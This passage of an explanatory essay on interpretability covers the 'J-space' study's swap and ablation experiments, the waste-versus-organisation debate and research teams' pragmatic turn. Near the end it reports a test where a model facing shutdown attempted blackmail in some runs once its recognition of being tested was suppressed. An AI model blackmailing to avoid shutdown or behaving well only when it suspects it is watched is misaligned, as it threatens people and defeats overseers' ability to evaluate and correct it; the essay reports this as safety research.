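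If a representation is a general summary of a concept, swapping it for another should change the answers to different questions about that concept. Replacing the representation of France with that of China changed the answers about the capital, language and continent as expected. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

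A further experiment comes closer to the strict test. The researchers found a direction for each unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split that direction into a part inside the J-space, which typically held 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the parts separately on 90 two-step questions gave these results:

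| Part swapped | Answer changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

In the bottom row, the researchers held the summary (the J-space part of the concept's representation) fixed and changed the details (the rest of that representation). This had little effect on the answer. They changed only that one concept's representation, so the experiment doesn't show that everything else in the model is unnecessary.

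They also found a point in the model after which some detail stops mattering. They replaced the vector for a country's name in the input with a mixture of the vectors for two names, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In the early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activations were close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly at a threshold. Later layers therefore received much the same input for any two mixtures on the same side of the threshold.

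### What happens outside the J-space

Many tasks don't depend on these variables. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's J-space direction for Spanish with the one for French. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

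Character counting gave a similar result. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and after a swap it answered 65. But the same swap didn't change where the model broke lines, and the lens showed no numbers while the model was only continuing the text. So a counting mechanism like the curve in Haiku seems to work outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and scores on summaries, translations and analogies fell well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school maths problems fell less if the model could write out its steps, presumably because it then had less to hold internally.

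The J-space fails the strict test as a summary of the whole model. About 25 of its directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they explain less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The model needs much of what lies outside the J-space to write fluent text. The J-space is a better summary of how the model reports or recombines information, but even there the swaps often failed.

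Some of these failures may come from the lens, which finds only concepts that a single token can name. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported an improved version that groups similar activations, averages each group separately and largely discards the noisy groups. This version shows intermediate steps more reliably, so the variables researchers find still depend partly on the tool.

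The comparison with the brain also has limits. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, responded to it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026). They see several close parallels with the human workspace, discuss where these end, and propose more tests. In the brain, the workspace depends on signals that travel back and forth between regions, whereas a transformer's layers run only once for each token. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

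The study also found evidence that models can build one result on another across their layers. Opus 4.5 received the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7". In the lens, 21 became the top-ranked of the three relevant values about 71% of the way through the model, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. The researchers confirmed this order by intervening on the activations.

This is one example in a different model, but all of it happens in the second half of the model, where Csordás and colleagues found little dependence between layers. Their methods measured the total size of each layer's effects, so they could have missed a calculation that uses only a small share of the variance. Newer models may also do more of this work internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at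 solving problems without writing down its reasoning.

### How to tell waste from organisation

The two positions are partly compatible. A model may need thousands of mechanisms because language has thousands of regularities, and training may still have built many of them badly. The positions still differ on how much complexity would remain in a well-built model with the same abilities.

Removing parts of a model and measuring the damage can't by itself show whether the complexity is waste, because the result depends on which abilities researchers test. Removing the J-space changed most next-word predictions far less than it changed the answers to two-step questions, so someone who tested only ordinary text might conclude that the model hardly needed it. The layers that Gromov and colleagues removed seemed unnecessary for general knowledge but not for mathematics. A backup head can also look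 redundant while the other heads are intact.

Three other experiments would separate the positions better:

| Experiment | Result that favours waste | Result that favours organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a model to be simpler, then test rare and difficult cases | It keeps all its abilities | Its average loss stays the same, but some rare abilities disappear |
| Train deeper models on problems with many steps | They take the same steps in smaller increments | They compute new intermediate results in the added layers |
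| Train the same model again from a different random start | The extra parts differ | The same division of work appears |

Researchers have only partial results for each. The models that kept under 0.5% of their attention connections come closest to the retraining experiment, but the targets they met were for average loss, which could hide damage to rare skills. The linear maps between the Qwen models suggest that added depth brings waste rather than organisation. Retraining Olah and colleagues' toy networks gave similar useful weights but different interference weights, so those networks contained both organisation and waste. Nobody has shown the proportions of the two in a large language model.

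All three experiments require researchers to say where one mechanism ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) describes how its pseudonymous author started from the idea that circuits compete during training much as organisms do under natural selection. The author came to think that defining a circuit's boundaries, which had seemed a technicality, was the main unsolved problem. If so, the number of redundant mechanisms in a model could depend on how those boundaries are defined, just as the size of a circuit depends on the choice of unit.

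### What research groups decided to work on

Research groups have had to choose their priorities without answers to these questions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for the real problem, trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and developing new methods only if these fail. It still leaves room for curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit and a practical task to check the results. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda presented case studies that had influenced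 the decision.

The same year, Leo Gao, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defended the goal of full reverse engineering. The case for it is clearest when two mechanisms behave the same in every available test. The goal still has many supporters. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists Gao among the people working on it and estimates that the field has the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers.

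On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team described a change in its research. According to Lindsey, the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing "model cognition at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey's practical reasons are that models' written reasoning may reveal less of what they are doing as they become more capable, and that the company increasingly has to investigate cases of unwanted behaviour.

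The J-space study shows how a partial description can help with this. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the scenario looked like a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed J-space directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model voiced this suspicion in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The researchers could therefore establish, without a complete circuit for the decision, that the model's good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

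These changes of priority suggest that the teams don't expect to find a short, complete explanation of a model soon, since a team close to finding one would have less reason to change course. But the changes aren't evidence that models are irreducibly complex. The need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour would justify the shift even if every model had such an explanation and researchers might find it in ten years.

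But the results of Adolfi and colleagues show that a simple mechanism can be very hard to find. To argue that a behaviour is irreducibly complex, researchers would need to show that no short set of variables predicts it, whichever units they use. Gao's continued support for reverse engineering doesn't show that models are simple.
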